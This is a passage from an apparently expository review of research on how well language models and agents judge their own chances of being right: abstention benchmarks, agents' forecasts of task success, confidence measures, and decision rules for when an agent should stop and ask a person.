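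These were models from 2025 or earlier. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in six families of open models. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were on average better at abstaining. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but don't state this.

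This supports the view that training keeps information models already have from showing in their answers. When every training problem has an answer, reinforcement learning never rewards a model for responding that there isn't one. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore added a penalty for reasoning that continues after the model has determined whether it has enough information. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models still answered ordinary questions well.

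Their training and test questions came from the same two collections, however, so the training may not carry over to other material. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning taught models to abstain but had limited effect on unfamiliar kinds of question. The paper's own method, for tax questions whose facts contradict each other, requires no training. One call to the model solves the problem while a second looks for contradictions, and if the second finds one, the program abstains regardless of the first call's answer. The program abstained on 70% to 83% of the contradictory questions, and the method lowered accuracy on sound questions by at most 5.1 points.

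The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. In the GPT-5 comparison, most questions had an answer that more work could find or check. In AbstentionBench, the problem is in the question itself, and a model can spot it without knowing anything about its own abilities. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable. If a model declines an answerable question because it would get it wrong, the benchmark counts this as a mistake, even though a user would want the model to decline.

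### AA-Omniscience and the value of declining

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they themselves lack the knowledge. It contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each question has a short, definite answer, and models have no access to search or other tools. The prompt includes the instruction that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

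Let $c$ be the number of right answers, $i$ the number of wrong ones, $p$ the number of partly right ones, and $a$ the number of questions that the model declines. The two main scores are

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. At launch, GPT-5 at its high setting was right on 39% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered 81% of the other 61% wrongly, or about 49% of all questions, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was right slightly less often, on 36%, but declined to answer more often and came first with 4.8. Only three of 36 models scored above zero.

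Scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the results page for a harder version of the test, listed Gemini 4 Carbon first at the start of November with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, answering 68% of the questions correctly.

These figures suggest that the leaders behave differently. Claude Fable 5.1's scores imply that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly, roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and only 5% wrongly. Leaving aside partly right answers, about 93% of Gemini's answers were right, compared with 76% of Claude's. Gemini leads because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions.

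Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. In September, an earlier version of the page listed a lowest rate of 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters.

A tiny model can get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. Suppose it answers only 120 of 6,000 questions and gets 60 right and 60 wrong. Half of its answers are wrong, so it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. But its hallucination rate is only 1%, because the 60 wrong answers are divided by the 5,940 questions it didn't answer correctly. A large model that gets 4,000 right and 200 wrong and declines 1,800 has a rate of 10%, although 95% of its answers are right. The net score separates the two models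 better, at 0 for the tiny one and 63 for the large one. Even so, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth at launch.

Among large models, too, both scores depend on how readily a model declines to answer, as well as on how accurately it estimates whether its answers are correct. For example, a perfectly calibrated model answering 100 questions might estimate a 95% chance of being correct on 40 of them, 60% on 30 and 10% on the other 30. The table shows its average results when it uses these same estimates with different cut-offs for declining.

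| The model answers if it is | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 90% sure | 38 | 2 | 60 | 36 | 3% |
| at least 50% sure | 56 | 14 | 30 | 42 | 32% |
| sure or not | 59 | 41 | 0 | 18 | 100% |

The model's self-knowledge is the same in all three rows. The net score is highest in the middle row because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, which makes 50% the best cut-off under the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues. This isn't in the prompt. A model that responds to the warning about wrong answers by answering only when it is 90% sure scores lower, even though a hospital might well want that caution.

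Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models recalled more facts but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. This agrees with the AbstentionBench result on size. It would make sense if hallucination rates largely depend on how developers train models to respond when unsure. The best model also varied by subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science and mathematics. The overall ranking would therefore be a poor guide for a company choosing a model for medical questions.

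## How well agents forecast the outcome of long tasks

When a model answers a trivia question, the outcome depends mostly on whether it has learned the fact. An agent fixing a bug in a large program may take fifty actions, reading files, running commands, changing code and reacting to the results. To forecast whether it will succeed, it has to predict actions it hasn't chosen yet and how tools it doesn't control will behave.

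Small misjudgements also compound over many steps, because the chances of getting each step right multiply, as they do for the claims in a long biography. If a task has 50 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has a 61% chance of success. At 98% per step, the chance falls to 36%, so an agent that overrates itself by one point per step will overrate its chance on the whole task by about 25 points. If the agent repairs half of its mistakes, its chance rises back to 61%. To forecast well, it must therefore also know how often it will catch its own errors, and Tsui's experiments suggest that models on their own miss most of the errors they make.

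### Before the work starts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut started with single-step tasks, the 1,140 programming tasks mentioned earlier. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability that they would solve each task, and separately had them attempt it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Only the Claude models became less overconfident, and apparently better at ranking, as their general capability increased. Even so, most Claude models ranked the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

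Being better at a task doesn't reliably make a model better at forecasting it. *BAGEN* (2026) tested whether agents could predict if a task was feasible within a budget. Across 20 combinations of model and environment, the correlation between this ability and success on the tasks was only about 0.35. On software repairs, a Claude Opus model solved the most tasks, but a Gemini model was best at predicting which were feasible.

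The test on open mathematical conjectures, cited earlier as evidence that leading models can rank problems, also shows how far their probabilities can be from the truth. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because they were already solved or had faulty wording.

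| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions among the remaining 87 problems. It solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Its estimates were better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. Its success rate was 3.3 times as high on the problems it rated at 75% or more (4 of 17 solved) as on the others (5 of 70).

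The ranking result is less certain than it looks because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely related problems. When the researchers accounted for related problems, on a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. They also did not specify how the model divided its effort. If it put more effort into the problems it had rated highly, that alone could have made the ranking look more accurate.

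The model also chose the problems itself, which can make it look more overconfident than it is in general. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 open problems, but rates 900 of them at 5% and 100 at 55%. Its average estimate over all 1,000 is right. But if it lists only the problems it rates above 50%, it will claim a 55% chance on each and solve about 10% of them. The 51-point gap in the experiment may be larger than the gap on problems that someone else had picked. Selection can also make the model look worse at ranking problems by its chance of solving them, because the list leaves out those it could have recognised as hopeless.

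Still, anyone who asks an agent which problems it should work on will face the same selection effect. The researchers' account of the failures suggests that the model was overconfident because it repeatedly treated a plausible first reduction as a full proof. For example, it estimated an 85% chance of solving a problem about a hyperbolic surface, and reduced the problem to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities, but could not prove them.

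### While the work is under way

An agent learns more about its task as it works, so Barkan and colleagues expected its estimates of its chance of success to improve. They tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes reported problems in real software projects. Each of ten models could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

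The results mostly contradicted the hypothesis. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked tasks significantly better in their final estimates than in their first. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and in some cases did worse.

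The Sonnet models at first got better at ranking tasks by their likelihood of success, then got worse. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, but the failures eventually caught up. For example, if all estimates start at 60%, those for eventual successes might rise to 85% after ten steps and those for eventual failures to only 65%. If both are near 90% after forty steps, the estimates no longer distinguish successes from failures. Several Sonnet models ranked tasks much better again after reflecting on their submitted work.

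*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence fell during the work, but the later estimates were no more useful. The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines in about four files. One agent did the work, and a second agent running the same model made separate estimates of the chance of success when the work was a quarter, half and three quarters done. The second agent could read the project's files but not run any code.

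With Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, although 27% of the fixes succeeded. With GPT-5.2-Codex it fell from 67% to 47%, and with Gemini 3 Pro from 87% to 67%. But the average estimates for tasks that eventually succeeded and those that eventually failed stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's average estimate fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded. At the three-quarter point, the AUROC was 0.53 for GPT, 0.52 for Claude and 0.64 for Gemini.

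The two experiments may show opposite trends because they differed in who made the estimate and how the researchers asked for it. The working agent judged its own progress in the first experiment, while the second used an observer instructed to look for signs of confusion. Half-finished work has gaps whether or not it will succeed, and the observer may have taken these gaps as signs of confusion.

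### Why early doubts are a poor guide in web research

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models that searched the web for answers to difficult questions and stated their confidence at every step. The average AUROC of this confidence was about 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were done. At the end it jumped to 0.85. Neither token probabilities nor combinations of several signals did better at any stage.

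Li and colleagues trace this to agents changing direction. One question asked for a school head who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for heads who became ambassadors, then for Nobel laureates' teachers, then for both together. Its confidence gradually fell from 70% to 55%. It then found Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and finished at 95%. Its early estimates were based on searches that it later abandoned.

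On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, agents changed direction in at least 87% of runs, 8.5 times on average. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change of direction, and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. This pattern held for both easy and hard questions.

Early estimates were more useful on Terminal-Bench, where Li and colleagues tested three of the models on tasks that require typing commands into a computer. Estimates made halfway through had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks, probably because commands alter files, which makes a line of work harder to abandon than a search. However, this comparison covers only 89 tasks and does not prove that lasting changes to files are the cause.

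The weak signal limits what a supervising program can do during a search. If it flagged every run with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, 68% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs. When the same cut-off was applied at the end of the run, 95% of the flagged runs were failures, but the flags caught only 46% of all failures. In a comparison using similar numbers of steps, restarting after a run finished with low confidence produced more correct answers than making the agent rethink whenever its confidence dipped.

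### Telling hard tasks from bad attempts

An agent's confidence can fall because the task is hard for it or because this particular attempt is going badly. An ordinary AUROC doesn't separate these two causes. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, and solves the first task nine times and the second once. If it always states 90% confidence for the first task and 10% for the second, its AUROC is 0.90, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

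*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separated the two by also comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Hathidara trained a small Qwen model on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and rewarded the model's estimates at each step for matching the final outcome. The method resembles RLCR, the training for honest confidence described earlier, except that the target is the result of the whole task.

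Training raised the ordinary AUROC over the first three steps of each attempt from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. The AUROC between tasks rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, but the AUROC between attempts at the same task did not improve significantly, going from 0.61 to between 0.59 and 0.66. The agent had learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task. In TextWorld, another text-based simulation, it did get better at telling successful attempts from failed ones in the first few steps.

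Calibration improved much more, with ECE falling from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara attributes much of this to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Before training, its average confidence was 48%, but it completed only about 20% of its attempts.

Hathidara also identifies a problem with measuring forecasts over a whole run. Successful attempts tend to end early, so an agent could appear to foresee failure just by becoming less confident as the run continues. In recorded runs from three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. The trained confidence scored lower than this predictor in two of the three environments.

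A model's activations may contain more information about the outcome than its statements do. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success on interactive Bash, SQL and Python tasks from the activations of three open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their predictors consistently did better than methods based on the agents' output. This extends the earlier findings on probes, which covered single answers, to sequences of actions, though only for fairly small models.

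### Judging the finished work

Kaddour and colleagues also compared estimates made before and after the work. Before the work, the estimating agent saw the task description and the project's files. Afterwards, it also saw the proposed fix. In a third version, it saw the fix and was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table gives the average estimates and AUROCs, with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

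| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

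The models were clearly overconfident, with estimates after the work averaging 34 to 55 percentage points too high. The estimates were also less accurate than simply assigning every task the model's true success rate, which would produce a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores from any method were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, respectively.

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the fix than after it, which is surprising because they had strictly more information afterward. But none of the differences is statistically significant, and with only 22 to 35 successes per model, the intervals are too wide to show that seeing the fix does harm. The safer conclusion is that it helped little or not at all.

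Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix distracts the agent from what makes the task difficult. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success because the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find without documentation. It gave 82% after seeing a fix that looked sensible but failed. In a small test, GPT rated its own fixes more highly than Gemini's, but Gemini also preferred GPT's, so favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the general pattern.

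The final estimates in web research were much better at ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.85, and the three models on Terminal-Bench reached 0.79 to 0.87. One likely reason is that those agents had done the work themselves and seen what their searches and commands returned, while the agents in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could only read the code. A command that crashes is better evidence of failure than anything in the text of the program. In web research, an agent can also check a candidate against every clue in the question, so its estimate may reflect a failure to find a good one.

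Those final estimates were still far too high. In web research, average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while the eventual success rate was 31%. Agreement between repeated runs required eight complete searches per question, yet it generally ranked answers less well than the confidence stated at the end of a single run. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where grouping the eight answers by meaning worked slightly better.

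### Confident errors in a folder of documents

An audit of agents that answer questions from documents shows how many errors such confidence can fail to reveal. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about a fictional investment firm. For example, an agent might have to find which version of a fund's rules applied on a certain date, and then whether those rules allowed a purchase. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole folder.

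Searching the whole folder lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 points. Of the wrong answers with a numerical confidence, 72% had a confidence of 80 or more. However, the marking rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Under a provisional re-marking, the share fell to about 50%.

By the original marking, the six models gave a confidence of 80 or more to 659 answers, of which 82% were right. They gave lower confidence to only 64 answers, of which 73% were wrong. Low confidence was therefore a good reason to check an answer, but most of the wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in some models than in others. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98, and 81% of them were right. Qwen3.8-Max was right on 93% of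 the answers it rated at 90 or more and on none of the ten it rated below 60.

Sánchez did not score abstention, so an agent that had found nothing still had a reason to give an answer. The percentages are for agents that must answer, and might be lower if the agents could decline.

### Asking the agent to look for bugs

Of the methods that Kaddour and colleagues tried, telling the estimating agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task, a fix added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue retrieves. The agent without this instruction gave the fix an 85% chance of being right. The agent told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would leave the field out of the results, and gave the fix, which did fail, a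 25% chance.

Such a prompt can improve calibration by lowering every estimate, which helps any overconfident model, or by lowering estimates for bad fixes more than for good ones. Only the second makes it easier to tell which fixes to reject. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful fixes and 12 on failed ones, so nearly all its improvement came from lowering estimates overall. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger falls on failed fixes suggest that the prompt helped both models find real faults, but the differences are not statistically significant.

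A simple correction can produce a general reduction more cheaply. Platt scaling uses marked examples to fit a curve that turns each stated confidence $q$ into a new estimate:

$$q' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

Applying the correction to GPT's ordinary estimates lowered their ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from looking for bugs. But the correction doesn't change the order of the estimates as long as $a$ is positive, so the AUROC stays at 0.58 and the corrected estimates are no better for choosing which fixes to check. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, which is worth paying only if it finds faults that the ordinary review misses.

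Newer models differ greatly in how strictly they review code, but strictness alone doesn't make them accurate. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports how often ten models accepted wrong code and rejected correct code. One can combine the two rates in a score called Youden's $J$:

$$J = 1 - \text{share of wrong code accepted} - \text{share of correct code rejected}$$

A perfect reviewer has a $J$ of 1, and one that decides at random has a $J$ of 0. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of wrong code and rejected 7.8% of correct code, for a $J$ of 0.15, the best of the ten. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4% of wrong code but rejected 58.4% of correct code, for a $J$ of 0.01. If half the code were correct, about 54% of the code Opus accepted would be correct, compared with about 51% for Astra. Astra's greater strictness would mainly leave more code for a person to review.

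### Tasks that take hours

Barkan, Kaddour and their colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the runs in Kaddour's study lasted up to about 15 minutes. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 engineering tasks that allow 4 to 18 hours each. In one task, an agent designs an electric aircraft, and a simulator then tests the design on 34 flights in conditions the agent hasn't seen.

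The tasks are scored on a scale with no pass mark, where 0 matches the design or program that the agent starts with and 100 is an estimate of what current technology allows. In most tasks, Cole and colleagues could score each submission both on examples the agent could test against and on hidden ones. All the models scored lower on the hidden examples, by 18 points on average, and they overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average. An agent that used its score on the visible examples as its forecast would have been about 18 points too high, so the models seem to have made little or no allowance for the drop.

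As in the earlier experiments, the evidence available to the agents was better for ranking results than for predicting their size. Each model attempted every task eight times. Choosing the attempt with the best visible score achieved about half the improvement possible by choosing with the hidden scores.

The size of the overestimate partly reflects how Cole and colleagues chose the tasks. They rejected any task on which a leading agent got two thirds of the way from the starting score to the ceiling. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this makes the models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary work. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the drop between visible and hidden examples as easily. That drop is also the more familiar problem. An agent that repeatedly adjusts its work to pass its own tests tends to do better on them than on anything else.

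In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents, mainly running on Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to predict how long tasks would take them. The agents mostly overestimated the time, whereas people typically underestimate how long their own tasks will take. An agent can therefore be too pessimistic about the time a task will take even if it is too optimistic about the result, so a user deciding whether a task is worth starting needs to correct the two forecasts separately.

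## At what chance of failure an agent should stop and ask

An agent that estimates a 73% chance of success still has to decide whether to proceed alone. That decision should depend on how bad a failure would be compared with taking up a person's time, and on how much the person could improve the result.

### Comparing the two options

Suppose success is worth $G$, failure costs $L$, and asking costs $c$, which covers the person's time and the delay. The agent succeeds with probability $p$ alone and with probability $q$ if it gets help. The expected values are

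$$\text{acting} = pG - (1-p)L, \qquad \text{asking} = qG - (1-q)L - c$$

Acting alone is therefore better when

$$p > q - \frac{c}{G+L}$$

Suppose help always works, a success gains $G = 10$, a failure loses $L = 10$, and asking loses 6. The agent should then ask if its chance of success is below 1 − 6/20, or 70%. If a failure loses 190 instead, the threshold rises to 97%. An agent with a 90% chance of success should therefore go ahead in the first case and ask in the second.

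The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a pattern-recognition program should reject a case instead of classifying it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, explain that the program should abstain when its expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from abstaining. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold for language models, assuming perfect help, and the exam-scoring threshold of Kalai and colleagues comes from a similar comparison.

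Real help is imperfect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects. If $q$ is 90% and a failure loses 190, the threshold falls from 97% to 87%. But asking then has an expected value of 9 − 19 − 6 = −16, so an agent below the threshold should leave the task alone, which has a value of 0. Acting is better than leaving it alone only if the agent's chance of success is above 95%.

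### What a wrong estimate costs

In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average, but succeeded only 35% of the time. With a threshold of 70%, an agent this overconfident would act alone, for an expected loss of 3 (3.5 − 6.5), when asking would have gained 4. With a threshold of 97%, it would ask, so its overconfidence would do no harm.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that a constant bias in an agent's estimate of its chance of success always raises the expected loss, because it has the same effect as moving the threshold for acting. If an agent overestimates its chance by 38 percentage points and acts only when its estimate is above 70%, it will act whenever its true chance is above 32%.

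Recalibration on examples marked right or wrong can correct the agent's average estimate. But if discrimination is near chance, every task gets an estimate of about 35%, and the agent has to ask every time. The table shows the effect on 100 tasks, 35 of which the agent would get right alone. A success earns 10 points, a failure loses 10, and asking loses 6, but the agent always succeeds when it asks. In the third row, the agent gives 20 tasks an 80% chance of success and the other 80 about 24%, and it would succeed at those rates alone.

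| Agent's estimates | Questions asked | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 73% for every task | 0 | −300 |
| 35% for every task | 100 | 400 |
| 80% or 24% (AUROC about 0.70) | 80 | 440 |
| Perfect foresight | 65 | 610 |

Most of the improvement in this example comes from correcting the agent's average confidence, which stops it from acting when it shouldn't. The agent can do some of the work without asking only if it gets better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, and an AUROC of 0.70 doesn't spare the user many questions.

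A model's average estimate of its accuracy can also be close to correct even when its estimates for some groups of cases are far off. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed decisions to a person. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But across groups of cases, its estimates ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on judging whether comments were toxic. A company with enough marked examples should therefore recalibrate separately for each kind of task.

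### A fixed threshold or a fixed number of questions

A fixed threshold needs both calibration and discrimination. Without calibration, the agent applies the wrong cut-off, and without discrimination, it treats every task alike.

An agent that can ask about a fixed number of tasks needs only a good ranking of them by chance of failure. If a person has time to check 20 of the day's 100 tasks, the agent can hand over the 20 it rates least likely to succeed. Franc and colleagues proved that, when the share of cases to accept is fixed, a score that orders the cases correctly by risk is enough. Recalibration that keeps this order, such as Platt scaling, therefore does little to improve the choice of which answers to accept, as Rabanser and Papernot found in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025).

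Ranking tasks by their chance of success works only if they have similar stakes and help is equally useful for all of them. Before any penalty for asking, a question is worth $(q-p)(G+L)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the chances of success without and with help, $G$ is the value of a success, and $L$ is the loss from a failure. Suppose help guarantees success and a success is worth 10. Asking about a task with a 90% chance of success is worth 20 if failure loses 190, while asking about one with a 40% chance is worth only 12 if failure loses 10. The agent should therefore ask about the first task before the second, even though ranking by chance of success would put the second first. If tasks arrive one at a time, the agent also needs a cut-off based on earlier tasks, but it may then use up its allowed questions too soon if the work gets harder.

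Cut-offs on raw stated confidence can behave quite differently from thresholds on a probability. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026), eleven models listed the information they needed for each of the 817 TruthfulQA questions and rated their confidence in each item. The models answered only if the average rating reached a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 80% increased abstentions only from 5.4% to 6.2% of questions, but raising it to 90% nearly doubled them to 12.3%.

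At that highest cut-off, Şenol classed 69% of abstentions as lost value and 31% as correct abstentions. If the models would have answered those 69% correctly, asking a person about the declined questions would be barely worthwhile if an agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 70%, but clearly worthwhile if that threshold is 97%.

### Risk per step and risk over the whole task

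An agent that applies its threshold to each step separately can take far too much risk. If a task has 100 steps and each is 99% safe, the agent will never ask at a threshold of 70%, or even 97%. But if the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing safely is only

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

In a task of about 100 steps, an agent would need to be about 99.64% safe at each step to have a 70% chance of getting through the whole task safely, and about 99.97% safe at each step to have a 97% chance.

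In practice, steps are rarely independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. When they planted mistakes in the earlier totals, models that didn't reason at length made more mistakes in later steps, while recent reasoning models were largely unaffected. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps therefore overestimates the affected models' chance of success after a mistake.

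Results on tasks of different lengths also don't easily show whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as it works. The research organisation METR plots agents' success rates against the time people need for each task. The philosopher Toby Ord first found that a constant risk per minute of human working time explained this curve well, but later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curves can't show how the risk changes during a task.

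Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry 10%. The average risk is 5.5% at the first step but only about 2.2% after 20 steps, because most of the runs that haven't failed by then are on the safer tasks. The risk within each task hasn't changed, so an agent that has completed 20 steps safely has evidence that its task is one of the safer ones, but not that the remaining steps are safer than the earlier ones.

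### Asking early, asking later, and steps that can't be undone

Asking early can prevent wasted work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an agent that takes 30 actions to build a table for a quarterly report before it detects that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

One study measured the effect of delay by removing information from 84 task descriptions and supplying it at a set point in the work. For one set of tool-use tasks, it measured the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the goal was unclear, the chance was 40% with no clarification and 78% with clarification a tenth of the way through. It fell to 50% at three tenths and 44% at the halfway point, and later clarification made no difference. When the agent didn't know which data to use, the chance was 33% without clarification, 46% with early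 clarification, 36% at halfway and 25% near the end, which was worse than no clarification. Some of these averages come from few tasks, but the fall for unclear goals is large.

It can also be worth gathering more evidence before deciding whether to ask. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success and asks for help below 70%. Asking now is worth 4 and acting alone is worth 2. A quick test would reduce the payoff by 0.5 and is equally likely to change the agent's estimate to 95% or 25%. At 95% the agent acts and expects 9, and at 25% it asks and gets 4. Testing first is worth 6.5 − 0.5 = 6, which is better than asking straight away. The average estimate is still 60% after the test, but the agent takes up the person's time only if its estimate falls to 25%.

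This argument works only if later evidence is informative and asking later is no more of a burden than asking now. In the web research described earlier, estimates halfway through were barely better than guessing, so an agent would have to do most of the search to learn much about its chances of success.

An agent has reason to put off asking only until it reaches a step that it can't undo. If a mistake in a draft payment costs 10 to fix but a payment sent to the wrong account costs 190, an agent with a 90% chance of being right should prepare the payment without asking, then ask before sending it. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that restoring a saved copy of the agent's earlier state doesn't reverse the payment, and that the agent may then send it again.

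### Bayesian self-escalation

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the choice between asking now and waiting as a mathematical problem. In its method, Bayesian self-escalation, a small model can pass a question to a stronger model partway through answering it. As the small model writes, a predictor trained on marked answers uses signals such as token probabilities to update $b$, the estimated probability that the answer will be right.

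Handing over costs $\gamma$, a wrong answer costs $L$, and the stronger model is right with probability $q$. Each further step by the small model costs $\kappa$, and step $t$ is one of $T$. Handing over is cheaper than finishing alone when

$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}$$

The first two terms are the same as in the earlier rule, with the value of success set to zero. The last term is the computation saved by stopping now, so the threshold is highest at the start.

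In a simulation with 40 steps, the small model was right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. The threshold began at about 83% and fell to 75%. Because the estimate started at 60%, below the threshold, the rule handed over 62% of questions after one step. The rule doesn't account for the option of waiting for more evidence and handing over later.

Shaikh includes this possibility by working backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, the program compares handing over now with paying for one more step and then making the best choice. The threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, where it jumped to 75%. The small model handed over 40% of questions instead of 68%, and accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.0%. Both accuracies exceed the stronger model's 90% only because the simulation makes that model's errors unrelated to question difficulty.

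The method depends on good estimates. If $b$ is the best estimate that the evidence allows and $\hat{b}$ is the one the program uses, then at the simpler threshold the extra cost of a wrong decision is at most

$$L \times \mathbb{E}\,|\hat{b} - b|$$

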